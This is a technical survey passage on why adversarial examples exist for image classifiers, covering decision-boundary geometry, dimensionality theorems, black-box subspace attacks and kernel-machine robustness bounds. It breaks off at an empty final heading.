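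One way to get good alignment is to collect gradient directions from many inputs and keep the k principal directions, those that account for most of their squared length. If ten directions account for 90% of it, the theory guarantees that they capture at least half of the gradient's length for 87% of inputs. In tests on MNIST, Dohmatob and colleagues found that one principal direction accounted for far more of the squared length than any other. The share of images that the classifier could be made to misclassify by moving them along this direction alone rose quickly with the budget. A strong shared direction helps explain why universal perturbations exist, which are single changes that work on many different images.

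The theory also explains why an attack can succeed by altering few coordinates. The possible changes to m coordinates form an m-dimensional subspace. If the gradient is spread over the whole image, a random set of m coordinates captures about √(m/d) of its length, as any other random subspace of that dimension would. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, a 2019 attack that alters as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000 in an ImageNet photograph and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. Here √(d/m) is 9.5, so the predicted change is about 9.5 r*. They also note that a typical input is about √d times as long as its distance to the boundary. Since √d is 388 here, a change of 9.5 r* is small compared with the image.

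Their proofs for neural networks cover random hidden weights and two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training, but not fully trained networks. They also ran projected gradient descent in random subspaces on trained networks, including an adversarially trained LeNet and a larger CIFAR-10 network, and the attack always fooled at least as many inputs as the bound implied. But they calculated those bounds with the term for changes in the gradient set to zero, so the experiments don't test the smoothness conditions. The agreement is evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat along random directions, as in the 2016 experiments.

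### Fifty perpendicular directions

If the boundary near an image is flat, an attacker who has used the direction n, perpendicular to the boundary, has no second useful direction at right angles to n. All such directions run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to C classes. If all C scores are linear near the input, the smallest change that alters the predicted class is a multiple of the difference between two of their gradients, so it lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions. With ten classes, there are only nine independent differences between the right class's gradient and the others, so a tenth direction perpendicular to all nine should never reach a boundary.

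Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found at least 50 such directions around every one of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the answer, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, stopping at 50 directions. This procedure is greedy, since it never revises an earlier choice, and each length is only an upper bound.

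They report each network's accuracy under changes of a given length along the first ten directions. Dividing by clean accuracy gives the number of the 100 images on which the change along a direction was no longer than the stated length:

| Length of change | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
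| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

On the ordinary network, a change of length 0.25 was enough to reach a boundary along the first direction for 98 images and along the tenth for 89. The linear picture, which allows only nine such directions, is therefore wrong even very close to the image. Liu and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because they treated each channel of an image as a matrix and recorded how an attack changed its singular values. They did not count the directions that reach a boundary.

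Paiton and colleagues then drew 100 random directions in each subspace spanned by the first two of these directions, the first three, and so on up to 50, and used bisection to find the boundary along each random direction. The average distance to the boundary rose smoothly but more slowly than the number of dimensions, with most of the rise in the first few. The boundary was usually not much further away between the 50 axes than along them, though in some images it was. They conclude that the boundary stays close to an image throughout large, continuous subspaces, contrary to an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are isolated.

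Slow growth is weaker evidence for this than the 50 directions are, because even with a flat boundary, the typical distance along a random direction grows only as √m in a subspace of m directions that includes n. Paiton and colleagues also left out boundary points with pixel values outside the allowed range, which in the worst case removed 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. Leaving these points out makes sense because they are not valid images. But more distant boundary points are more likely to be left out, so the remaining distances are probably shorter than average.

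The distance also grew much faster on MNIST. A change of length 2 fooled the ordinary MNIST network on 98% of images along the first direction but only 27% along the fourth. On CIFAR-10, at a length of 0.25, the corresponding figures were 98% and 93%. For more than 95% of MNIST images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Paiton and colleagues think this is because most pixels in these images are already close to black or white, which leaves little room to change them.

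They measured curvature at the boundary points along the first ten directions for 50 images, using networks with a smooth φ so that the second derivatives exist. Every point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, so the boundary bends towards the image along some directions and away from it along others. The curvatures were clearly larger within the subspaces of adversarial directions than within random ones. This fits both sets of results: the boundary is almost flat within a random subspace, where the distance follows the √(d/m) formula, while a search that picks its directions finds where the boundary bends. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it, especially near them.

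Paiton and colleagues argue that several earlier formulas for curvature are wrong. They tested two of them on spheres, where every curvature should be one over the radius. On spheres of radius 10, a formula from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli was off by an average of 31,000 or more. The errors they report for the other formula, which Poole and colleagues published in 2016, are exactly what one extra zero in the list of curvatures would produce, so that formula looks sound. Their criticism of earlier counts of adversarial directions is more serious. Some researchers had constructed perpendicular directions and then clipped the pixel values. When Paiton and colleagues repeated this on 100 MNIST images, no two directions were still perpendicular.

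The training method affected the distance to the boundary more than the choice of network did. Paiton and colleagues repeated their ResNet-50 measurements on a larger network, WideResNet-70-16. With ordinary training, the boundary was at a very similar distance in both networks. With adversarial training, it was further away in the larger network, but this difference was much smaller than the one between ordinary and adversarial training. The two are similar convolutional networks, so the result may not extend to models as different as kernel machines.

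### Containing a closer example and finding it

Adding directions to a search space can never increase the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because the larger space contains every change in the smaller one. An attack with a fixed number of steps or queries can still do worse in the larger space.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) found in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that a gradient attack can succeed more often in a smaller search space. They tested attacks under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, with and without a cap on the change to any single coordinate. The cap reduces the permitted changes rather than the number of directions, but the principle is the same. One attack fooled the ImageNet model ViT-B/16 on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. Every change permitted under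 the cap is also permitted without it, so at least 67.25% of the images have an adversarial example in the larger space, and the uncapped attack missed some of them.

In all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset tested with ordinary training, some cap of 32/255 or lower on the change to each pixel kept at least 95% of the attack's success. So these attacks do not depend on large changes to a few pixels, even though they tend to produce them. But the cap has to apply during the search. Clipping a finished change to the cap reduced success by up to 88 percentage points, because the attack could not spread the lost change over other pixels.

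Black-box attacks have a sharper version of the problem, since each query yields so little information. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, analysed an attacker who sees only the model's labels. Starting from a point on the boundary, the attacker takes B tiny random steps, notes the side on which each one lands, and averages the steps with plus and minus signs to estimate the gradient. If the steps come from an m-dimensional subspace that captures a share ρ of the gradient's length, the estimate's expected alignment with the true gradient (the cosine of the angle between them) is about

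0.8 · ρ · √(B/m).

The result assumes that the steps are at right angles to one another, so B can be at most m. Over a whole ImageNet photograph, ρ is 1, m is 150,528, and 100 queries give an alignment of 0.02. A random subspace gives the same alignment, because it has fewer directions but ρ falls to √(m/d), and the two effects cancel exactly to leave 0.8 · √(B/d). An attacker with 100 queries therefore learns about as much as a perfect search of 64 random directions would reveal, whether the space has 1,000 directions or 150,000.

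A well-chosen subspace avoids this limit. Gradients of image classifiers tend to vary smoothly across the image, so Li and colleagues tried subspaces of coarse patterns and others built from the gradients of reference models. With a sixteenth of the directions, these subspaces could capture half of the gradient's length. Li and colleagues report an alignment of about 0.06, but their formula gives 0.04, which is twice the value for the whole space.

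In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) tested random subspaces on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with at most 2,000 score queries each. Results improved until the subspace had about 500 dimensions and then barely changed, although the full space has 3,072. They took this as a sign that the problem has fewer dimensions than it appears to, but the query limit may explain it equally well. Their attack used two queries per direction, so it could try at most 1,000 directions. According to Li and colleagues' formula, the size of a random subspace stops mattering once it exceeds the number of directions tried.

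Replacing the random directions with the gradients of up to nine other networks reduced failures sharply. Yan and colleagues developed this into an attack that needed a median of 60 queries to fool one CIFAR-10 network, compared with 266 for the best earlier method they tested, and the failure rate fell from 1.2% to 0.3%. The reference networks had different designs from the one under attack, and the method still worked when they were trained on a small, separate set of images. Liu and colleagues later trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, on a reference model's gradients. Confining several existing black-box attacks to the compressed space made them succeed more often with fewer queries.

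## Do inputs with more dimensions bring adversarial examples closer?

The √(d/m) theorem compares searches of different sizes around the same input and takes r* as given. It does not determine whether r* shrinks when inputs have more coordinates, as when photographs have more pixels. Part of the answer comes from geometry and applies to every classifier, including networks, kernel machines and sets of hand-written rules. The rest depends on the data and the kind of model.

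### Concentration of measure

If half the surface of a sphere of radius 1 is widened by 0.1, it covers 55% of the surface in three dimensions and about 99% in 500 dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, it misses fewer than 2 points in 100 million. As with random steps, each coordinate is typically about 1/√d, so almost the whole surface lies close to the equator, wherever the poles are.

Of all sets that cover half the surface of a sphere, a half-sphere gains the least area when widened by a given distance. So if a set covers half of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, where d is large, almost every point on the sphere lies within a few multiples of 1/√d of that set, whatever its shape. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Two random points on the same sphere are much farther apart, at about 1.41.

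### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used this geometry to link error rates to distances. In their artificial task, every input lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. Suppose a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, with μ at most one half. They proved that the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error on it is at most about

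Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d.

In the proof, the error region of a given size that leaves the other points furthest away on average is a cap around one pole. Heights towards the pole follow the same bell curve as random steps, so a cap that covers 1% of the sphere starts at a height of 2.33/√d. A typical point has a height near zero and is therefore about 2.33/√d from the cap. In 500 dimensions, this distance is about 0.10.

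This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so the limit is the same for every model family. The limit also rises very slowly as models improve. For the distance to increase from 0.10 to 0.21, the error rate has to fall from 1% to about 1.6 in a million.

Gilmer and colleagues then trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million random test points. But a gradient attack restricted to the inner sphere, where every point has the same correct label, found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Under the theorem, a network with an error rate of 1 in 10 million could have an average distance of at most 0.23.

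They also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the theoretical limit. At equal error rates, the design made little difference on this task.

The theorem does not apply to a model that makes no errors at all. One of the three designs squares the outputs of its hidden units, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, the ellipsoid fitted between the two spheres, and neither sphere had any adversarial examples. With a million training examples, the boundary cut through one of the spheres along more than half of the ellipsoid's 500 axes, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points.

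*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the result from spheres to any input distribution with concentration of measure. If a classifier has a constant error rate on such inputs, most inputs are close to an error. For inputs with d independent coordinates, changing on the order of √d of them is enough to reach an error.

Photographs and scanned digits are not like this. Gilmer and colleagues showed this on MNIST, whose images vary far more along some directions than others. They built an artificial error region at the far end of the direction of greatest variation. It contained 1% of the images, yet the average L2 distance from an image to the region was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with a lower error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. So on MNIST, the test error rate alone does not explain why adversarial examples are so close.

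### When are adversarial examples unavoidable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, dropped the assumption that the model makes errors. Their inputs fill a cube, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class's inputs, relative to inputs spread evenly over the cube. Then a random input from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

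1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected a misprint in the exponent of the original statement. The proof resembles the widening of the half-sphere. The inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of the cube, so widening that region by ε covers nearly all of the cube. The safe inputs lie in the tiny volume left over, and an input from the class falls there with probability at most U times that volume.

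If U is 1, a change of length 1 is enough for at least 99.3% of inputs. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, d, so the guaranteed L2 length stays the same as d grows, while the mean squared change per coordinate, ε²/d, falls. The cube also gets larger. Two random points are typically 22.6 apart in 3,072 dimensions and 283 apart in 480,000. The same expression holds for L-infinity, but it guarantees nothing at a budget such as 8/255.

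U is 1 only if the inputs are noise, with independent and evenly spread pixel values. Suppose every pixel value in a class lies between 0 and 0.5. The class then fits into 2⁻ᵈ of the cube's volume, so U is at least 2ᵈ. With 3,072 dimensions, the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube.

Shafahi and colleagues used this problem to argue that higher dimension alone does not bring adversarial examples closer. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions by b² and every L2 distance by b, but they proved that it otherwise leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged. In their experiments, networks trained in the ordinary way were easier to fool on the larger digits. With adversarial training, the distances to adversarial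 examples grew in proportion to the side of the image, as the theorem predicts. CIFAR-10 photographs, with 3,072 dimensions, were much easier to attack than digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the photographs being more complex and therefore more widely spread.

### Are real images too localised for these theorems?

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its inputs in a very small volume. If a classifier withstands all L2 changes up to ε except on a share δ of inputs, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ or more of its inputs in a set whose volume shrinks at least as fast as exp(−dε) as the number of dimensions d grows. They call such a class "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localised" to avoid confusion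 with concentration of measure.

A robust classifier must exist if the classes are both localised and well separated. Localisation alone is not sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same small region. In one example, the first class surrounds a fixed point on a high-dimensional sphere, with distances from that point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread over the rest of the sphere. A single flat boundary separates them, and only a tenth of the first class lies within 0.01 of it, whatever the dimension. Shafahi and colleagues' bound places no limit on robustness here because the first class has unbounded density. The proof that a robust classifier exists gives no general method for training one.

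Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how localised real image classes are by fitting each class with a box aligned to its principal directions. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 pixels a side, the average volume was about exp(−0.80d). At that volume, Shafahi and colleagues' bound would apply only to mean squared changes above about 0.25, but attacks on these images need less than 0.001. At 96 pixels a side, the estimate was exp(−2.91d). Part of the rise from 0.80 to 2.91 may be an artefact, because the narrowest sides of the box come out too narrow when there are too few images for the number of dimensions. Each class had about 30,000 images, made by altering 300 originals, in 27,648 dimensions.

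The more relevant question is how much robustness the data would allow. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for a region that contains a given share of images and gains as few others as possible when widened by the budget. A classifier that is wrong only inside this region would have the lowest possible error rate under attack. They compared these regions with networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially:

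| Images and L-infinity budget | Error rate under attack, best region found | Error rate under attack, network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.2% | 53.0% |

They matched the regions roughly to the networks' clean error rates. On MNIST, the network was close to the best region found, but on CIFAR-10 the gap was large. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found better regions by searching among those with a flat boundary. They estimate that concentration of measure would allow a robust accuracy above 93% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The regions are not classifiers that anyone knows how to train, but the estimates are good evidence that something other than concentration of measure limits current networks.

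### A √d effect in neural networks

One possible cause is how engineers initialise networks. The harm an L-infinity attack can do grows with the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, just as it grows with the sum of the absolute weights in a linear score. Designers usually draw a network's initial weights with a variance of one over the number of inputs to each unit, so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. In a single unit with d inputs, the absolute value of each gradient entry is then about 1/√d, and the d values add up to about √d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that this sum also grows as √d at initialisation for most common network designs.

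Under L2, the gradient's length stays constant as d grows, so the adversarial distance need not shrink. But the L2 size of a fixed change per pixel grows as √d, so the network still becomes more vulnerable to changes of the same visual strength. In experiments, this effect persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, but heavier penalties on large gradients weakened and eventually eliminated it.

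This explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to the classifier rather than the data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that higher resolution should make image classification easier, because neighbouring pixels become more alike. Their proof relies on random initial weights and does not apply to other model families.

### The same pictures at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by shrinking the same high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. The images came from three collections, VegSeed (15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 kinds of food) and ResynthDB (AI-generated images, which the classifier has to trace to one of ten generators). For each size and collection, they trained four network designs, once with no defence and once with each of three defences, for 192 networks in all. A gradient attack then altered each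 image in small steps until the network's answer changed. For each network, they report the mean squared change within which the attack succeeded on 90% of images.

This measure is an average over all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. With three colour channels, d is three times the square of the image's side, and the L2 length of a change is √(d × mean squared change). When the side grows from 64 to 400 pixels, d grows 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000. The L2 length therefore falls only if the mean squared change falls more than 39-fold.

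| Images and network | Fall in mean squared change | Fall in typical change per pixel value | L2 length at 64 pixels | L2 length at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, most robust network at each size | 15-fold | 3.9-fold | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| VegSeed, ResNet50 | 5.6-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.72 | 4.55 |
| Food-30, ResNet50 | 5.6-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet | 23-fold | 4.8-fold | 0.65 | 0.85 |
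| ResynthDB, ResNet50 | 235-fold | 15-fold | 0.80 | 0.32 |

All of these networks had adversarial training. The typical change is the square root of the mean squared change. The 15-fold fall on VegSeed is from EfficientNet, the most robust design at 64 pixels, to ResNet50, the most robust at 400. For ResNet50 alone, the fall was 5.6-fold.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the number of dimensions grows. This is true when measured by the change per pixel, which fell in every row of the table, but the total L2 length of the change rose in four of the five rows. The total length also rose for all 12 combinations of convolutional network and defence on Food-30. On ResynthDB it fell for most versions of ResNet50 and MobileNet but rose for every version of EfficientNet, so the effect depends on network design even when the images are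 the same.

If larger images only repeated the same pixels, as in the enlarged digits, then at the best achievable robustness the mean squared change would stay constant and L2 lengths would grow 6.25-fold from 64 to 400 pixels a side. If the L2 length stayed constant instead, as in the bound for evenly spread inputs, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. The networks usually fell between these two cases, losing robustness compared with simple enlargement but less than a constant L2 length would imply. Some of the trend could also reflect how well the attack worked at each size.

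### The extra cost of choosing the wrong class

A class-targeted attack has to reach the region of one particular class, which may be much smaller than half of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended Shafahi and colleagues' theorem to this case. If the classifier assigns at least a share V of the cube to every class, the extra L2 length needed is only about √(ln(1/V)/π). For ten classes of equal volume this is 0.86, whatever the number of dimensions d. As d grows, the extra length's share of the total mean squared change shrinks to zero.

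The proof again assumes that the density of each class stays bounded as d grows, which their own box estimates contradict. It also assumes that V stays fixed, which they consider reasonable for an accurate classifier. But nearly all of the cube consists of images that look like noise, and we can infer little from a network's accuracy on photographs about how it divides up such images.

In the experiments, class-targeted attacks needed a mean squared change a few times larger than attacks that accepted any wrong class. These are the ratios for the most robust network at each size, averaged over target classes:

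| Images | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Food-30 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| ResynthDB | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

For the hardest target class, the ratios were between 3.0 and 6.5. The relative increase in perturbation length fell on the first two collections but not on the third. The extra L2 length needed on Food-30 rose from 1.7 to 3.2, although the theory predicts a constant limit. Targeting a chosen class remained feasible at every input size, but the measurements only partly support the predicted trend.

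### How much space does a network assign to a class?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that the decisive factor is the dimension of the region that a network assigns to each class, not the dimension of the input or the data. They define this region as all inputs to which the network gives the class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability exceeds 0.9.

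They estimate the region's dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

This estimate equals k if k directions have equal variance and the others have none. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it equals 2. The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space of k dimensions, the second distance is more than t times the first with probability t⁻ᵏ, so the two distances are almost equal when k is large. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with k, so its results for these regions are lower bounds.

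For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real photographs of one class it was about 10. For an ordinary ImageNet network, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for photographs. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250. Some samples from the most robust networks looked like dogs, deer or horses, while those from ordinary networks looked like noise. One of the robust networks had 71% robust accuracy at 8/255, still well below the 93% that Prescott and colleagues' estimate allows.

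Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with more dimensions is closer to everything else. In their toy model, the region is a filled k-dimensional ellipsoid inside a D-dimensional cube. Each direction missing from the ellipsoid adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point, because the squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. For the sizes they chose, the squared distance falls from about 500 for small k to about 50 when k equals D. In the real networks, the squared distance from random noise to the region similarly fell from about 600 for the lowest participation ratios towards zero for the highest. For one class, they also measured distances from photographs, which were slightly shorter than those from noise and strongly correlated with them.

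A network's probabilities vary continuously with its input, so any input with a probability above 0.9 is surrounded by a small ball of inputs that are also above 0.9. The region of such inputs therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions in every network, robust or not. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples are spread, which depends on how they were found. If the region is close to the starting noise, the search stops almost at once and the samples are still nearly pure noise. A million samples of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 in 3,072 dimensions and 131,000 in 150,528, which are almost exactly the values for the ordinary networks. Short distances would therefore produce high participation ratios even if dimension did not affect the distances.

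The 90% confidence threshold also excludes many CIFAR-10 photographs for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the ones they classify correctly. It includes most of them for ordinary networks, whose confidence is often 95% or more. The correlation with robust accuracy does not establish that high dimension causes vulnerability. Training a network to lower the participation ratio and then attacking it would test this more directly. Salvatore and colleagues studied only networks, so it is also unknown whether the correlation holds in other model families.

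## Why might a kernel machine be harder to fool than a neural network?

Concentration of measure limits every model family in the same way. So if kernel machines are harder to fool than neural networks, the reason must be the functions they compute or how people train them.

### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too close to linear, whereas some earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. In a weighted sum of many coordinates, tiny changes with the right signs add up to a large change in the total. When the researchers shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error rate of a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. They expected deep networks to behave similarly, because designers choose units that are easy to train, and those units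 are nearly linear. The function max(0, z), for example, is linear on either side of zero.

For contrast, they tested a radial basis function (RBF) network. The output of an RBF unit depends on the distance from a centre μ and fades in every direction, for example as exp(−β‖x − μ‖²). A Gaussian kernel machine is a weighted sum of such units, one centred on each training example. These are the results on MNIST digits after a single fast gradient sign step with ε = 0.25:

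| Model | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear scores) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout network is a neural network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. On images of pure noise, the maxout network gave some class a probability above one half for 98% of the images. Softmax regression did so for 60% of them, but the RBF network never did.

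Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples", meaning that the networks have low confidence when they are fooled. But the RBF network they tested still misclassified more than half of the altered digits. Low confidence protects a system only if it may decline to answer. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) added this option to deeper RBF networks and reports that they resisted several attacks, though they were slightly worse at classification.

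The 55.4% is also hard to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues give no error rate for the RBF network on unaltered digits, so some of these errors may have nothing to do with the attack. A single gradient step is weaker against a curved model than a linear one, so an attack with many steps might have fooled the RBF network more often.

The fading of RBF units matters less for a kernel machine than one would expect from the comparison. Far from the training examples, all the scores approach zero, but the machine still outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is also close to an ordinary input, so if the change is small compared with the kernel's length scale, the units' outputs have barely faded.

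RBF units also generalize poorly to new inputs because they respond only near their centres. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with RBF and other quadratic units, but every version that was nonlinear enough to resist attack had a high error rate even on its training data. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) also found that networks of highly nonlinear, RBF-like units were hard to train by gradient descent. Kernel machines avoid this difficulty because their centres are fixed and training adjusts only the weights. For the usual losses this is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

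No training method can make a purely linear classifier nonlinear, but a neural network with enough hidden units can represent a function that is constant around every training example and changes only in between. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits altered by their single-step attack, and its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random shifts of ±0.25 per pixel left the error rate at 86.2%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained against a single-step attack remain vulnerable to attacks with many steps, so the drop to 17.9% overstates the gain. Still, at least part of the weakness to the single-step attack came from ordinary training.

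### Two perfect classifiers of four pixels

Fawzi and colleagues proposed instead that a classifier is easy to fool if it is not flexible enough for its task. Their task of telling vertical lines from horizontal ones can be solved by hand when the image is 2 by 2 pixels. A vertical line fills the left or right column, and a horizontal line fills the top or bottom row. Pixels on the line start at 1 and the others at 0, and then 0.05 is added to every pixel in vertical images and subtracted from every pixel in horizontal ones.

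Number the pixels so that x₁ and x₂ are the top and bottom of the left column, and x₃ and x₄ are the top and bottom of the right column. One linear classifier uses the total brightness:

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 − 1.

The score is 0.1 for both vertical images and −0.1 for both horizontal ones, so the classifier makes no errors. But darkening all four pixels of a vertical image by 0.05, a change with an L2 length of 0.1, brings the score to zero.

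A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line instead:

f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃).

Each factor is the difference between two diagonally opposite pixels. The score is 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones, and the small difference in brightness doesn't affect it. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to make the two pixels in one of the diagonal pairs equal. The smallest change that does this moves both pixels by 0.5 and has length 1/√2, or about 0.71. So two classifiers with perfect accuracy have adversarial distances that differ by a factor of seven. In L-infinity, the distances are 0.05 and 0.5, which differ by a factor of ten.

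Training could not have made the linear classifier robust. Fawzi and colleagues proved that when two classes are equally common, the average adversarial distance of any linear classifier that makes no errors is at most half the distance between the class averages. In this example, that limit is exactly 0.1. Their limit for quadratic classifiers depends on the average products of pairs of pixels and is usually much higher.

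Both limits are upper limits for a whole family of models, whatever the training method, so a trained model can fall well below them. For airplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10, before any allowance for errors, the limit was 0.06 for linear classifiers and 0.87 for quadratic ones. But the support vector machine with a quadratic kernel had an average adversarial distance of 0.03, slightly less than the linear one's 0.04. The quadratic family could be more robust in principle, but ordinary training did not make it so. Fawzi and colleagues suggested that either a more flexible family or a better training method might help.

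The example shows an advantage of flexible models over linear ones, but not of kernel machines over neural networks. If u = x₁ − x₄ and v = x₂ − x₃, then |u + v| − |u − v| always has the same sign as uv, and each absolute value is the sum of two units of the form max(0, z). A network with four hidden units can therefore have the same boundary as the quadratic classifier, and so the same adversarial distance of 0.71.

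A Gaussian kernel machine trained on the four images can learn either kind of boundary. By symmetry, training gives all four images weights of equal size, positive for vertical lines and negative for horizontal ones. If the length scale σ is short, the nearest training image dominates the score, and the boundary runs about halfway between the vertical and horizontal images. If σ is long, the similarity is close to 1 − ‖x − x_i‖²/2σ². The ‖x‖² terms of the two classes then cancel in the weighted sum, and the score depends mainly on total brightness, as it does for the linear classifier. Solving for the boundary gives an adversarial distance of 0.70 at σ = 1, 0.50 at σ = 2 and 0.12 at σ = 10, although the machine classifies all four images correctly in each case. The choice of σ matters more here than the choice between a network and a kernel machine. Yadav and colleagues also measured higher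 robustness at shorter length scales on real images.

### A guaranteed radius

For a kernel machine, we can calculate a distance within which no attack can succeed. It depends on the function norm B, which measures how sharply the score can vary. For two classes,

B² = Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j K(x_i, x_j),

where the α_i are the weights of the training examples. Many training methods penalize B² to prevent overfitting.

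The derivation treats the kernel as a product of vectors. For every input x there is a feature vector Φ(x), usually with infinitely many entries, such that K(x, z) = Φ(x)·Φ(z). The score is then w·Φ(x) for a fixed vector w of length B. With a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel, K(x, x) = 1, so every feature vector has length 1, and the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2K(x, z). *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) uses this relation to connect changes in the input to changes in the feature vector. For the Gaussian kernel, a change of length r moves the feature vector by

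√(2 − 2 exp(−r²/2σ²)).

The score can change by at most B times this distance. If the score at the input is g away from zero, the attack has to change it by at least g, so

g ≤ B √(2 − 2 exp(−r²/2σ²)).

Solving for r gives the guarantee:

r ≥ σ √(−2 ln(1 − g²/(2B²))).

With σ = 1, g = 1 and B = 10, the fraction g²/(2B²) is 0.005 and the guaranteed radius is 0.1. If there are more than two classes, g is the top score minus a rival class's score, and B is the norm of the difference between the two score functions. The guaranteed radius is then the smallest radius over all rival classes.

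For the Laplacian kernel, exp(−r/σ) replaces exp(−r²/2σ²), and the result is

r ≥ −σ ln(1 − g²/(2B²)).

With the Laplacian kernel, the same numbers give a guaranteed radius of only 0.005, a twentieth of the Gaussian one. The Laplacian similarity has a sharp peak at zero distance, so a small change in the input moves the feature vector further than it does with the Gaussian kernel. When g/B is small, the guaranteed radius is about σg/B for the Gaussian kernel and σg²/(2B²) for the Laplacian.

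This does not make Laplacian machines easier to fool, because values of B cannot be compared across kernels. Each kernel has its own measure of how sharply a function varies. In Yadav and colleagues' tests, smoother kernels reduced robustness, the opposite of what the two formulas might suggest.

### Why the guarantee does not settle the comparison

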